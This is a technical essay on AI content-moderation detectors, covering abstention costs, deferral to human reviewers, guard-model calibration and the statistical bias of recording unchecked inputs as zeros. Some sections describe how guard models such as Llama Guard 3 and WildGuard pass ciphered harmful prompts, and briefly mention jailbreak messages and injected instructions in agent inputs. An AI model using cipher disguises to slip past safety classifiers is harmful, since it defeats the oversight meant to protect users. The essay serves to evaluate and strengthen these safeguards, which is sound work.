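Selective risk is undefined when the answer rate is zero. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) reports such a case in a system that searches copies of a computer's memory for malware. The system gave no decisive verdict on any of 43 copies. Even with all its safeguards against uncertain verdicts switched off, it sent 41 to review and labelled the other two "anomalous unknown". Its error rate is therefore undefined, as is that of OpenAI's `hate` category on images sent alone. If a developer counts that category's zeros as answers, however, the answer rate becomes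 100% and the error rate equals the share of hateful images, a seemingly low 2%.

Recording a score of 0 for an unchecked input also defeats any system that selects cases for review by confidence. Such systems usually treat scores near the threshold as doubtful and scores near 0 or 1 as certain, so the unchecked input would appear to be among the most certain cases and would be the last to reach a reviewer.

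### Deferring to someone who can also be wrong

Chow's rule assigns every review the same penalty, which assumes that all reviewers are equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result learning to defer. They train the model to minimise the errors of the whole system, including those of the person who receives the deferred cases. They prove that the older approach is the special case in which that person's expected loss is constant. Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but performs poorly on tumours that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these tumours, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

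Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is for the model to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. They also showed that training a model by itself and then comparing its confidence with the expert's can perform poorly, because a simple model may use its limited capacity on cases the expert already handles perfectly and do badly on the others. Training the model and the deferral rule together lets the model concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak. Work cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the approach to groups of experts that change and to controlling how the workload is shared.

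Unsupported images show why this comparison has to account for how serious each kind of error is. At the 2% prior rate, a program that clears every image unseen is right 98% of the time, compared with 86% for the native speakers whom Sabadin and colleagues tested. If all errors are treated as equally serious, the program is the better choice and no image ever reaches a person.

With the invented costs, the reviewers win, though not by much. If a reviewer errs at rate e on both harmful and harmless posts, the expected cost of reviewing an unchecked post is

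0.5 + e × (0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.5 + 2.98e.

If the reviewer is wrong 14% of the time, review has an expected loss of about 0.92, slightly less than the 0.98 for blocking. Above an error rate of about 16%, blocking has the lower expected loss. If the reviewer does not know the language and has to guess, the expected loss of review rises to 1.99, almost as much as allowing the post unseen. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in companies, argues more generally that a deferral rate alone does not show whether a system is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases.

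### A test on texts and videos

Earlier studies of deferral in moderation mostly used comments labelled for toxicity. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and 1,500 short videos in twelve languages. The researchers tested seven general-purpose language models on the texts and nine on the videos. Each model could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The researchers then trained a small statistical model to estimate the chance that the language model's answer was right, based on the answer itself and several measures of confidence. When that chance was low, the case went to human reviewers.

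The test set held about 900 of GPT-4o mini's judgments on the texts, of which 150 were wrong. The best method based on a single confidence measure sent 331 judgments to reviewers, while the new method sent 148. The reported costs were $132 for the single-measure method, $38 for the new method, and $127 for trusting the language model every time.

The dollar figures overstate the benefit. The cost formula adds the cost of each missed error and subtracts a credit for each error a reviewer catches, so it counts the same saving twice. At the study's prices, an error costs about $0.85 and a review about $0.54, so 148 reviews alone would cost $80. The published accuracy scores imply that the new method sent reviewers about 105 of the 150 errors, and the simpler method about 117. Counting each cost once gives totals of roughly $120 for the new method, $210 for the simpler one and $127 for no review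 at all.

The new method therefore caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But it saved little compared with never reviewing, because a review in this study costs 64% as much as an error. By Chow's rule, a review is then worthwhile only if the language model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. In the running example, a miss costs far more relative to a review, so a review is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 0.5%.

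The results on the videos were less consistent. Reviews for GPT-4o mini fell from 107 to 80, but for two of the nine models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B, the new method cost more than trusting the model every time, even by the generous formula.

The two "inconclusive" answers are useful because they give a reason for abstaining. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing or unclear evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with an unclear definition to improve the policy. An unsupported input, such as an image, should instead go to a detector that can read it or to any moderator who can see it, since either might settle the case at once. A new policy or a second request to the same detector would not help.

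### When nobody knows the costs

A platform may know what it pays reviewers, but the damage from harmful content it misses is much harder to estimate. Bachar and colleagues based their estimate on the business a company loses when customers leave after undetected errors. This leaves out the harm to people targeted by hateful posts.

Exact losses are often unnecessary, however. With the loss from a wrongful block kept at 1 and from a review at 0.5, review has the lowest expected loss for the unchecked post once the loss from a miss exceeds 25, and for the assessed negative once it exceeds about 233. Between these two values, the platform should review the unchecked post and allow the assessed negative. Below 25 it should allow both, and above about 233 it should review both.

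*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) uses the same costs for wrongful removal and review but sets the cost of a miss at 5, below that range, so a platform with those costs would allow the unchecked post. Yadav ran a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. The model's confidence was no better than chance at finding the comments that divided the raters, but it identified comments worth the cost of a review better than a signal designed to detect disagreement did.

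Chow's rule explains why. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected loss of 0.5, equal to the loss from a review, so reviewing it doesn't reduce the expected loss. Yadav repeated the comparison for 15 combinations of losses, and confidence did better in 12. It did worse only where a miss was weighted just twice as heavily as a wrongful removal. For platforms with calibrated probabilities, Yadav recommends ranking comments directly by the expected loss of the best automatic action.

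The choice of detector also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block. If 2% of posts are harmful and either error counts as a loss of 1, the error rates Hu measured give an expected loss per post of 0.11 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B. If a miss counts as 100 instead, OLMo's expected loss rises to 1.18, which is worse than blocking every post without checking it, while Qwen's rises only to 0.36.

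A platform that cannot assign a loss to abstaining can set a target instead. It can cap the error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases it must answer and minimize the error. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which answers when the expected loss is below a threshold, and that only the threshold differs. Choosing the target still requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable.

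### When reviewers are scarce

Most platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so they must also decide which doubtful posts reviewers see first. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), an early study with a simulated moderator, found that reviewing the comments the model was least sure of worked better than reviewing those with the highest toxicity scores. An unchecked post with a score of zero would come last under either method.

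Under Chow's costs, an unchecked post may deserve review before a flagged one, depending on what the platform does with posts it cannot review. If it blocks them, reviewing an unchecked post lowers the expected cost by 0.48, from 0.98 to 0.50. Reviewing a flagged post with a 27% chance of harm lowers it by only 0.23, because blocking that post is less likely to be a mistake. If the platform instead allows unreviewed posts, the order reverses, because review lowers the expected cost by 1.5 for the unchecked post and by over 26 for the flagged one.

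Scarcity also limits what the platform can learn. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models a queue in which an AI system picks the next post for each free reviewer and then trains on the reviewer's decisions. If unchecked images never reach a reviewer, the platform collects no labels for them and cannot check whether its 2% estimate is right. Reviewing a small random sample of these images would at least test the estimate.

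### Unequal abstention

Abstaining can reduce a classifier's average error rate while barely reducing it for comments about some groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a toxicity classifier on 160,000 comments and tested it on 20,000 others. When it answered only the 70% of cases it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. On comments that mentioned white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more however many cases it declined. The test set had only 276 such comments, so the exact figure is uncertain. The classifier was highly confident in many of its wrong answers on these comments, so declining the least confident cases did not remove those errors. For comments that mentioned women or men, abstaining nearly eliminated the gap with other comments.

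Surana found that a training method meant to help the worst-served groups did not solve the problem. The classifier's error rate on the cases it answered rose as it abstained more, because its confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

The choice of reviewers also matters. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares reviewers from the general population with a group matched to Reddit's users. The Reddit-matched group gave women less protection from comments they perceive as toxic, while the difference for men was usually much smaller. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), which studies messages that mix languages, warns that deferral can create unfairness depending on who gets escalated and how accurately.

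Abstaining on unsupported input avoids misplaced confidence, because the decision does not depend on a score. But it can be even more unequal, since it affects everyone who uses the unsupported form. Suppose a detector does not support a language in which 2% of posts are harmful. A platform without reviewers who read the language can block every post, even though 98% of them are harmless, or allow every post and leave the language's speakers with no protection from the harmful ones.

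## Whether a detector can tell that it has not read an input

Declared coverage is the range of input types, languages, lengths, file types and categories of harm that a detector's developers say it can assess. A program can check whether an input falls within that range before the detector runs. Inferred coverage is an estimate of whether the detector understood a particular input that it accepted. For instance, a detector may accept romanised Hindi without understanding it.

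### Checking declared coverage

Developers of guard models often state the models' limits clearly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a model that checks users' messages in 46 languages but not the chatbot's replies. *AprielGuard* (2025) leaves images and speech to future work. *ExpGuard* (2026) names Hindi and Thai among the languages that one version of Llama Guard added.

The software also needs to check the input's length. Suppose a detector accepts 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a user uploads a document of 10,000. If the software cuts off the end to make the document fit, a low score covers only the first 80%, and the rest is unchecked. The software can count the tokens first, then either split the document or record that part of it was not checked.

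A guard model can miss many harms outside its declared categories. Hu tested four guard models on a broad mixture of harms. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items. A developer who had compared those four types with the test's categories would have expected many of the misses.

Language is harder to check than length because the software first has to identify the language of the message. It may misidentify romanised Hindi as English, especially in a short message, and then treat the message as being in a supported language.

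### Why the detector's own confidence is a poor guide

Most recent guard models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". To get a confidence score, researchers take the probabilities the model gave to those two words and rescale them to add up to 1. If "safe" has probability a and "unsafe" has probability b, the confidence in "safe" is a / (a + b). No value of this score means that the model could not read the input. For example, if a were 0.0009 and b were 0.0001, the model would have put 99.9% of its probability on other words, but the reported confidence in "safe" would be 90%.

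A classifier's confidence score comes from the same model that may have failed to read the input. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave guard models a single blank space in place of a user's message. WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5%, Llama Guard 2 98.9% and Llama Guard 3 90.5%. "Safe" is correct for a blank space, but WildGuard would have produced the same 99.5% if a software fault had deleted a hateful message before it reached the model and left only a space.

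Guard models can also base a verdict on the wrong part of the input. Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge a chatbot's reply that consisted of a blank space. The model gave the reply an average probability of 63% of being safe when the user's message was safe, but only 16% when the message was unsafe. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found the same weakness in newer models. When they attached 250 safe replies to an unsafe message instead of a safe one, the share that Qwen3Guard called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for messages and replies, hardly changed their verdicts.

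A high score may also rest on a fragment of the text. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to the models a tenth at a time, several models jumped from a low probability of harm to near certainty at a single phrase. In another test, they added harmless filler around the decisive phrase. Several models did much worse, depending on where the phrase appeared, even though the whole text was within the models' length limits.

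### Calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration, the match between a detector's confidence and its accuracy, by the expected calibration error. They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|.

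Suppose a detector gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 68 (85%) are right, and 20 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 12 (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and 0 points. Weighted by each group's share of the verdicts, they give a calibration error of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points.

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration error of nine open guard models on twelve datasets. On users' messages, the average error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On chatbots' replies, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. On messages written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. The researchers left out commercial services such as OpenAI's because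 they could not read the services' scores directly as probabilities.

Lek and colleagues tested more recent models, along with their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. The table gives the average calibration error and the average logarithmic penalty, and lower is better for both.

| Guard model | Calibration error | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 |
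| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |

Newer models are not clearly better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 has a higher calibration error than Llama Guard 3. The figures also depend heavily on the test data. WildGuard's error is 10.9% here but was 14.4% on the messages that Liu and colleagues used. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost equal calibration errors, but Llama Guard 4's logarithmic penalty is over three times as high, which suggests that it makes some mistakes with extreme confidence. Answering "50%" every time would give a penalty of 0.69, which is lower than Llama Guard 4's.

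A detector can be perfectly calibrated without reading any input. If 2% of images are hateful, a program that opens none of them and gives each a 2% chance of being hateful is perfectly calibrated. A real model can come close to this. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error (12.7%) of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful items.

An average can also hide a group of inputs that the detector can't read. In the running example, a post that the detector has checked and cleared has a 99.79% probability of being safe. Suppose that 5% of posts are in a script the detector can't read, that it clears them all with the same confidence, and that only 98% of them are safe. The gap of 1.8 points affects only a twentieth of the posts, so it adds about 0.09 points to the calibration error, which is too little for anyone to notice. To find the problem, a developer would have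 to measure posts in that script separately, and they would have no reason to do that unless they already suspected a problem.

### Asking a second model

If a detector can't tell whether it has read an input, another model might be able to. *CorrectGuard* trains a second model to predict whether a guard's verdict is right. The second model is meant for services whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' messages. To imitate a change in the kind of input, *CorrectGuard* uses 13 datasets, each time training the second model on 12 and testing it on the one left out.

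The second model's estimates were useful for ranking verdicts but inaccurate as probabilities. The lowest calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was 20.6%, higher than that of any guard in the table above, though the data were harder. *CorrectGuard* therefore advises against using the estimates to calculate how accurate a guard is in deployment. The second model can also fail on the same input as the first.

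A detector that reads the message itself at least adds new information, whereas a program that only reprocesses the guard's score does not. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies a classical statistical result to this case. For any given miss rate, no rule, combination or wrapper that uses the same information can reduce wrongful blocks below a certain rate. Ray also notes that calibration guarantees require the harmful inputs encountered in use to resemble those used for calibration, which inputs in an unfamiliar script or file type do not.

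Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a more general limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. If a cryptographic assumption holds, then for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

### Looking inside two guard models

A guard model that passes a harmful prompt may have failed to read it, or may have detected the harm and answered "safe" anyway. The block rate is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. More training on verdicts may help a guard that detects the harm, but it won't help one that doesn't.

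In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two failures in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They altered each of 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign prompts on matching topics in 19 ways, most of them ciphers. For every altered prompt, they recorded each guard's verdict and its internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

The researchers used a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to test whether the activations carried the harmful content. They trained it to separate harmful from benign prompts using the guard's activations on ordinary text, then applied it unchanged to the altered text. A probe retrained on altered text could have learned any difference between the two sets of prompts, even if the guard had not read them. They counted a prompt as represented if it scored higher on the probe than three quarters of the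 benign prompts altered in the same way.

The probe was prone to false readings, and most of the paper is about ruling them out. The table shows how many of the 19 alterations remained usable after each test.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Comparison among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Comparison with text the underlying model cannot decode | 4 | 4 |
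| Probe tested only on prompts it was not trained on | 3 | 4 |
| Verdict compared with harmless text in the same frame | 3 | 3 |

The usual test shuffles the labels "harmful" and "benign" and measures how often the shuffled labels give a result as good as the probe's result on the real ones. But the harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the benign ones 74, so a probe could pass by responding to length. Shuffling the labels only among prompts of similar length removed most of the apparent successes.

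Zhang and colleagues next asked the language model underlying each guard to write out the original text. One model failed completely on 12 of the alterations and the other on 14. If the guards are no better at decoding than the models they come from, a probe reading on those alterations can't reflect harmful content, so those readings served as a baseline that any real finding had to exceed. A probe trained on a prompt in its ordinary form may also recognise the altered version without detecting harm. Testing only on new prompts to exclude this removed one more alteration for Llama Guard 3.

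The last test concerned the verdicts on altered prompts, each of which came with a fixed introductory sentence. For one alteration, WildGuard blocked 25 of the 100 harmful prompts. But it blocked 44 of the 100 benign prompts when they appeared unaltered after the same sentence, so its blocks for that alteration were not evidence that it had recognised harm.

One alteration produced a clear result for both guards. Llama Guard 3 represented the harm but still passed the prompt in about 8 cases out of 100, and WildGuard did so in about 7. Depending on which prompts the researchers held back, the estimates ranged from 2 to 16 for Llama Guard 3 and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard. If they had held none back, the counts would have been 17 and 23. The other surviving results were weaker, and their ranges included zero. One alteration per guard was only a control because it barely disguises the text.

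The most striking early result did not hold up. For one cipher, the probe suggested that Llama Guard 3 had represented the harm in 77 of 100 prompts but blocked none of them. The underlying model could not decode that cipher at all, so the probe was almost certainly responding to surface features.

### Recording "unmeasured" as its own result

Zhang and colleagues gave the probe reading three possible values: represented, not represented and unmeasured. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts in any cipher. The researchers report most of the cipher conditions as unmeasured rather than concluding that the guards cannot read ciphers. Their probe found no usable signal there, but it is simple and reads only one position in one layer of the model, so it could miss content that is present in another form.

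Their software therefore returns no value for an unmeasured condition. If it returned "false", any later program would count the condition as one that the guard had failed to read, and a developer might pay for better decoding when the fault lay elsewhere. The block rate for the same condition is still a valid measurement, so a prompt can have a known verdict without a known explanation, just as a post can have a valid hate score for its caption but none for its picture.

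The researchers also report that they initially misread one of the guards. It produces some formatting before its verdict, and they read the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the position of the formatting, where almost none of the model's probability was on either word. Comparing the two probabilities still produced an answer every time, and they measured a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. They now record how much of the total probability falls on the two words and treat a low figure as a failed reading. Any developer who computes confidence by rescaling two probabilities can add the same check, which would catch the invented case above, where the two words had 0.1% of the probability between them.

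The study covers only two guards and one set of English prompts. It shows that information about harm was present in the activations, but not that the guard could have used it for the verdict. To test that, researchers would have to remove the information and see whether the verdict changes.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Most developers cannot inspect activations, and commercial services give their users no access to them. Developers can instead test whether an input looks unlike the material the detector was built for, which is the basis of novelty rejection. Signs that are easy to check include characters from an unexpected script and low confidence from a language identifier. A more elaborate method converts each input into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its distance from known examples. A model other than the detector should do the conversion, because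 otherwise a failure to read the input may distort both the verdict and the distance.

These filters make many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are unfamiliar, and that a filter catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,900. Only about 14% of the 575 flagged posts are then unfamiliar. That may be acceptable if the next step is a second detector that takes little compute, but it is a poor reason to block anyone. An unusual script is also no sign of harm in itself. HaloGuard 1.0's training data includes both safe and harmful examples in every language so that the model would not learn to associate a script with harm.

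A developer can adapt the restatement test that Zhang and colleagues used to check more directly whether a model can read an input. The developer asks a language model to write out what sample messages in each language or format say, then compares the answers with a trusted version. The comparison has to focus on the words that carry the content, because Zhang and colleagues found that a restatement could closely match the original character by character while leaving out the harmful part. A good result shows that the tested model can read the language or format. A guard built on that model probably can too, but a commercial detector of unknown origin may not be able to.

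### Sending known positives through every channel

Laboratories run samples they know to be positive to check that a test works. Antivirus software has an equivalent, the EICAR file, a harmless text file that scanners report as malware by agreement. Harm detectors have no standard test items, but a developer can write some, such as an insult aimed at an invented people, which breaks the hate policy but hurts nobody. The developer then sends suitable versions through each channel the platform accepts, such as captions, pictures, attachments and chatbot replies.

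If a working channel has 90% recall, the detector will miss a violating item 10% of the time, and three independent ones in a row only 0.1% of the time. Three misses are therefore strong evidence that the detector does not read the channel for that category. For hateful pictures sent to OpenAI's endpoint, this result can already be predicted from the documentation. The test is more useful where coverage is documented, or where the platform's own software may have dropped an attachment before the detector received it.

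Each harmful test item needs a harmless counterpart, because otherwise a detector that flags everything would pass. WildGuard blocked 45 of the 100 benign prompts in the study by Zhang and colleagues, even in ordinary text. The rest of the request should also be harmless. If a developer tests the reply channel with a harmful reply to a harmful question, a model like Qwen3Guard may flag the reply because of the question, making the channel seem to work even if it doesn't.

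If one detector passes a test, that is little evidence that another will. On one of the 19 alterations, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of the 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none. Developers also need to repeat the tests after each update, including updates that a provider makes without changing the model's name. The tests can't cover every unreadable form, because people looking for such forms will try ones that the developer did not think of. Developers also can't make or collect test images of child sexual abuse.

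### Validating on the deployer's own kind of harm

Known positives show that a detector responds to a channel, but a few obvious examples can't show how much real harm it catches there. Published benchmarks are an uncertain substitute. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that moderation datasets often reflect the labelling policy of whoever collected them, which may differ from that of the platform using the detector. Results also vary greatly with the material. The 13 datasets in *CorrectGuard* include both ordinary harmful requests and instructions hidden in material that AI agents read. Across these datasets, three recent guard models missed an average of 46% to 59% of harmful items, while wrongly flagging 10% or less of the harmless ones.

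A platform that is allowed to read its users' posts can label a sample of them and measure recall for each category, language and type of content. The recall estimate is more precise when the sample contains more harmful posts. If a detector catches 45 of 50 harmful posts, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be between 79% and 96%. If 2% of posts are harmful, reviewers have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen posts to find 50 harmful ones. Labelling only the posts that the detector flagged would make its recall appear to be 100%, because the harmful posts it missed would never enter the sample.

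## What happens to statistics when a blank is recorded as a zero

Platforms add up their detectors' results to estimate how much hate they host, whether it is increasing and how much of it they catch. Suppose a platform receives a million posts in a month, 700,000 texts and 300,000 images. Its detector, like OpenAI's, checks only text for hate, and we assume for now that it makes no errors on text. It flags 7,000 of the texts, or 1%, as hateful.

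The platform's overall hate rate depends on what its database records for the 300,000 unchecked images. If it records a 0 for each one, the average over all posts is 7,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.7%. If it records a blank, a typical database query skips the images and returns 7,000 / 700,000, or 1%.

### Why the values are missing

The statistician Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes values to go missing. That process is the missingness mechanism. The textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits Rubin with sorting missing-data problems into three categories:

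- **Missing completely at random.** Every value has the same chance of going missing. A server fault that loses one score in a hundred, whatever the post contains, is an example.
- **Missing at random.** The chance may depend on facts that the platform has recorded, such as a post's length. Among posts that match on those facts, it does not depend on the missing value.
- **Missing not at random.** The chance depends on the missing value even among matching posts. This happens if hateful images exceed a size limit more often than harmless ones, or if people who post hate choose forms that the detector can't read.

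The name "missing at random" is confusing because the values need not go missing randomly in the everyday sense. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) complain in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that even statisticians have used it inconsistently.

Values that are missing at random can often be estimated. If the detector times out on half of all long posts, and 2% of the long posts it did check are hateful, the platform can apply the 2% to the other half. In symbols, let y = 1 if a post is hateful, z = 1 if the detector checked it, and v stand for the recorded facts. The assumption is that

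P(y = 1 | v, z = 0) = P(y = 1 | v, z = 1),

so the overall hate rate is the average of the rates among checked posts, weighted by how common each v is:

P(y = 1) = Σ P(y = 1 | v, z = 1) × P(v).

Whether the detector checks a post for hate depends only on the type of content, which the platform has recorded. The hate values for unsupported images are therefore missing at random by Rubin's definition, and missing by design. This allows an analyst to ignore why the values are missing, but the formula still requires the hate rate among checked images, and no images were checked. An analyst who uses the 1% rate for text instead is making a separate assumption, that hate is as common in images as in text.

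The platform can still infer the hate rate in text and the exact number of images that went unchecked. Because the detector skipped images regardless of what they showed, a random sample of images would represent all of them. The platform can't infer the hate rate in images, or tell which of two countries has more hate if users in one post more images. If the database records unchecked posts as zeros and doesn't record content type, the platform can't even tell which posts were checked.

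### Zero is an assumption about the images

An analyst who fills in zeros assumes that P(y = 1 | z = 0) = 0, which means that none of the 300,000 images is hateful. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) points out that the evidence reveals nothing about the distribution of missing data, so only a strong assumption can single out one possibility. Filling in zeros is as strong as an assumption can be, because it fixes the label of every image. Using the text rate of 1% would fix only the share of hateful images, not which ones they are. Zero is also the lowest possible rate, so any error makes the overall hate rate too low, by the share of posts that went unchecked multiplied by the hate rate among them.

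Conclusions become less believable as an analyst assumes more, a general trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He also shows that the available data can never refute an assumption that concerns only the missing values. To disprove the zeros, someone would have to open one of the unchecked images and find that it is hateful.

Collecting more posts doesn't help. A standard 95% confidence interval around the platform's 0.7% runs from 0.68% to 0.72%, and ten million posts would narrow it further, but it accounts only for sampling error. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, separates sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which do not. Each extra batch of posts includes more unchecked images, so the interval narrows around a number that may be wrong.

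### What the data allow without any assumption

Manski's alternative is to ask which hate rates are compatible with the data. Every post is either checked or unchecked, so the overall rate splits into two parts:

P(y = 1) = P(y = 1 | z = 1) × P(z = 1) + P(y = 1 | z = 0) × P(z = 0).

The platform knows three of the four quantities on the right. The fourth, the hate rate among unchecked posts, could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in 0 gives the lowest possible overall rate and putting in 1 gives the highest:

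- lowest: 0.01 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.007, or 0.7%;
- highest: 0.01 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.307, or 30.7%.

The gap between these bounds always equals the share of posts that went unchecked, so here it is 30 percentage points. Treating the stored zeros as real scores gives the lower bound, so a platform that publishes that figure is presenting its best possible case as an estimate. Here are the results under several assumptions.

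| Assumption about the images | Hate rate in images | Overall hate rate |
|---|---|---|
| None is hateful (stored zeros) | 0% | 0.7% |
| As hateful as texts (blanks skipped) | 1% | 1.0% |
| The running example's prior rate | 2% | 1.3% |
| At most ten times as hateful as texts | 0% to 10% | 0.7% to 3.7% |
| None | 0% to 100% | 0.7% to 30.7% |

Statisticians have long objected that such bounds are too wide to use. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later judged the results too large to be useful. The objection is partly fair here, since nobody believes that every image on the platform is hateful. But a platform that rejects 30.7% has to state its own assumption, as in the fourth row of the table, so that readers can judge whether "at most ten times" is reasonable. The width of the bounds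 also shows how much the platform could learn by looking at some images.

### A random audit of 3,000 images

The platform draws 3,000 of the 300,000 images at random, and reviewers find that 90 of them are hateful. The estimated hate rate in images is 3%, higher than the 2% prior, and the overall estimate becomes

0.01 × 0.7 + 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.016, or 1.6%.

The 95% interval for the images is roughly 2.4% to 3.6%, so the overall interval is about 1.4% to 1.8%. By reviewing one image in a hundred, the platform has narrowed the overall range from 30 percentage points to less than half a point. Even a sample of 300 images, with 9 of them hateful, would have narrowed it to about 1.2% to 2.4%.

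The audit works because the platform chose the images at random, so chance alone decided which ones went unreviewed. This makes the missing-at-random assumption credible, as it is in a randomised experiment. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible in data that researchers merely observe, and suggests that an ideal randomised experiment may be the only setting where scientists agree that it is. Images that users have reported are no substitute for a random sample, because people report the worst ones. If reviewers looked at 3,000 reported images and found 900 hateful, the same arithmetic would give an overall rate of 9.7%.

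Recording unchecked inputs as zeros can also reverse the apparent trend. Suppose images grow from 30% to 50% of posts while the hate rates stay at 1% for texts and 3% for images. If the images are unchecked and recorded as zeros, the overall hate rate appears to fall from 0.7% to 0.5%, when it has actually risen from 1.6% to 2.0%.

All these figures assume that the platform measures text without error, and no real detector does. With the running example's 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate, a detector would flag 6,300 hateful texts and 34,650 harmless ones, or 5.85% of all texts, although only 1% are hateful. An analyst who knows both error rates can work backwards:

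(0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01.

When harm is rare, this correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. If the analyst put that rate at 5.5%, the same flags would imply a hate rate of only 0.4%. It is safer to audit a random sample of texts as well.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Individual native speakers misjudged 14% of the deliberately difficult messages that Sabadin and colleagues used. If reviewers misjudged all images at that rate, they would call about 16% of them hateful when only 3% are. An audit of rare harm therefore needs several reviewers for each doubtful image.

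### Verification bias

Judging a test only by the cases it flagged is a mistake medical researchers call verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA level is above a threshold. Researchers therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer, and any accuracy figure that leaves those men out is biased.

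Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that their method takes the proportions with and without the disease among patients whose condition doctors verified, and uses them to calculate the expected numbers among the rest. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered a breast cancer test's estimated recall ("sensitivity" in medicine) from 97% to 86%.

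The same method works for harm detectors. In the running example of 10,000 posts, the detector flags 670, of which 180 are harmful, and clears 9,330, of which 20 are harmful. Reviewers check all the flagged posts and a random tenth of the cleared ones (933 posts), and find 2 harmful posts among those cleared. Counting only the harmful posts that reviewers found gives a recall of 180 / 182, or about 99%. The correction multiplies the 2 misses by 10, because reviewers checked a tenth of the cleared posts, and gives the true recall of 180 / 200, or 90%.

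This recall estimate is right partly by luck. The sample could easily have held 4 harmful posts, which would give a recall of 82%, or none (about a 12% chance), which would give 100%. In the PSA article's simulations, the correction was also inadequate when there were few false negatives, as is usual for a good detector of rare harm.

The correction fails altogether if the platform stores unchecked posts as negatives, because it assumes that unreviewed cleared posts resemble reviewed ones. Of the million posts, the detector clears about 659,000 texts at the running example's error rates for text, and 700 of these, or 0.11%, are hateful. If the reviewers sample only texts, but the analyst applies their result to everything recorded as "not flagged", including the 300,000 images, the estimate is about 320 hateful images, whereas the audit points to 9,000.

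### Stored zeros as training labels

Companies often use old moderation records to train new detectors. Suppose the platform trains a detector for hateful images on its 300,000 stored images, each with a 0 for hate. If 3% are hateful, the training data contain 9,000 hateful images labeled "safe" and none labeled "hateful". A model can fit these labels perfectly by classifying every image as safe.

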